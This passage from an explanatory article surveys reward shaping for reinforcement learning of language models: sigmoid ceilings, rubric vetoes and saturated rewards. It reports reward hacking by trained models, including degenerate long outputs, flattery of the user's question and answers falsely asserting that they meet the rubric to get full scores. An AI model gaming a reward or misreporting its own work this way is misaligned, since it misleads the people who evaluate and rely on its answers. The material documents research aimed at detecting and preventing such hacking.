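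They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, which uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. A language model then compared the results with the starting model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates include a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, clipped near its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
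| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Raw score, rescaled to its range so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Clipping the score did not help, probably because the limit was one standard deviation above the running average, so it rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score and a stronger KL penalty each reduced the hacking.

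The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in the earlier experiments. Fu and colleagues used a single, weak KL penalty for this comparison, while Wang and colleagues compared models at equal distances from the base model. The log-sigmoid's lack of a floor may also have hurt its performance, since very negative rewards can make the critic's task harder.

To test the second principle, Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted three points to the right. Its slope is about 0.0004 at the starting point, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary curve, but 0.75 at a lead of 3, compared with 0.05. The policy learned slowly and later began to hack the reward. The hacking may have occurred because the shifted curve gives nearly all its reward at leads where the reward model is unreliable. The model's predicted preference for the policy's answers matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, or a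 lead of 1.4 points, but became a poor guide above that. The ordinary sigmoid can rise by only another 0.2 beyond this point.

The sigmoid did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. Under GRPO the benefit was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B finished with a win rate of about 0.62 with the sigmoid and 0.52 with the raw score, but Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no critic for the sigmoid to stabilize. Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which enlarges the small differences near the ceiling again.

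### Saturating criteria and vetoes

Rubrics can use ceilings too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on writing, conversation and instruction-following with rubrics that score several dimensions of an answer. They supplemented the weighted sum of these scores with a rule that makes the reward for any one dimension level off beyond a threshold, to encourage balanced improvement. Another rule has the opposite effect, stretching the differences between high-scoring answers because their scores tend to bunch together. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5 with the whole system, which doesn't show how much either rule contributed.

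A third rule is the veto, a hard gate on the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) writes a rule of this kind as

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

where each s is 1 if the answer passes a check for a known exploit and 0 if it fails.

Huang and colleagues needed the veto because in early runs the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter based on what they found. It gave a zero to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or that included praise of the answer itself, for instance as well structured and comprehensive. The researchers report that this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made longer training useless.

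A saturating reward would only have limited what self-praise could earn, whereas a veto takes away the whole reward. But a veto works only against exploits that someone has already noticed. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on science questions in which self-praise became dominant. The model had first learned to imitate answers whose author could see the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance. One that ended "The response meets the rubric criteria" received the full score of 1. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A ceiling does not protect against this measurement error, because the false claims raised the answer to the maximum score.

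### Errors among the best answers

A ceiling can also make good and excellent answers score almost the same. The reward then barely favors the excellent ones, and small errors in the score can determine which kind becomes more common. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much scoring errors among such answers matter.

Their analysis ranks the base model's answers to a prompt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), once by the score and once by true quality. If q(u) is the true rank of the answer with score rank u, ideal training with KL coefficient β gives an average true rank of

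∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is also the win rate against the base model. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. With β = 0.1, the top tenth by score makes up 63% of the trained model's output and the bottom half less than 1%.

The table applies the formula to a correct score and to two faulty ones, each of which ranks half of the answers in reverse order:

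| β | Correct score | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

As the penalty weakens, errors among the worst answers stop mattering. When the errors are among the best answers, the win rate rises and then falls, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues also found that a score that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can come close to the ideal result at moderate distances from the base model.

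By the same formula, if a ceiling gave every answer in the top half the same score, the win rate would approach 75% as β shrank. It would approach 50% if the score ranked the top half in reverse, and 100% if it ranked every answer correctly. A ceiling therefore helps when the scores above it are misleading and hurts when they are accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make them accurate. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then showed it two answers and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. For one medical question, two strong answers had tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned. The "good" pairs came from a weaker model than the "great" ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics:

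| Rubric | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weaker answers | Win rate, health | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Agreement is the share of pairs in which the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer. Ties count as errors, so 40% does not mean the rubric was worse than guessing. In longer runs, the models trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on one pair, peaked early and declined quickly. The models trained with rubrics refined on the four diverse pairs declined much later.

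These results fit the theory, though not perfectly, since the diverse pairs gave the best model after training but not the highest agreement on strong answers. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles so that the rubrics and the judgments would reflect the same standards. The HealthBench scores, which use criteria from physicians, show much the same trend.

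### Many cheap features and an early stop

A ceiling on each feature's reward removes the incentive to inflate one feature without limit, but it increases the relative reward for raising many features. Suppose a reward adds up the sigmoids of ten features, all starting at 0. Raising one feature by 10 points adds 0.50 to the reward, while raising all ten by one point each adds 2.31. Rubric coverage has such ceilings because each criterion counts only once, and the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained learned to cover more criteria in longer answers. *Focal Reward* (2026) estimates how close strong answers already are to full marks on each criterion, and weights each criterion according to the room left. This moves effort away from saturated criteria, but a policy could still meet the others superficially.

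A ceiling also creates an incentive to stop improving an answer once it is good enough, and even to sacrifice quality above that level. Under the sigmoid, a fall in an answer's lead from 6 to 4 lowers the reward by only 0.016, so a bonus of 0.02 for brevity would outweigh it. With the raw score, the same fall would lower the reward by two points.

If every answer in a group reaches the ceiling, their rewards are identical and GRPO gets no training signal from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward, if that reward gives a model's answers nearly equal scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of groups with identical rewards while a model alternated on a fixed schedule between learning to answer and learning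 to write rubrics. It was 27% to 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Their method checks whether the answers in such a group differ. If they do, it trains the rubric writer to separate them, and if they are nearly the same, it skips the group. This method beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks they tested.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adds wrong answers to groups in which every answer succeeded. This restored the training signal more reliably than adjusting the reward statistics did. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach to a ceiling by raising the probability of exceeding each level of reward, with extra weight on the rare highest levels. This helped in tasks such as navigating mazes and making code more efficient, where programs can measure success quite accurately. With a learned reward model, the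 same extra weight would fall on the scores that Fu and colleagues found least reliable.
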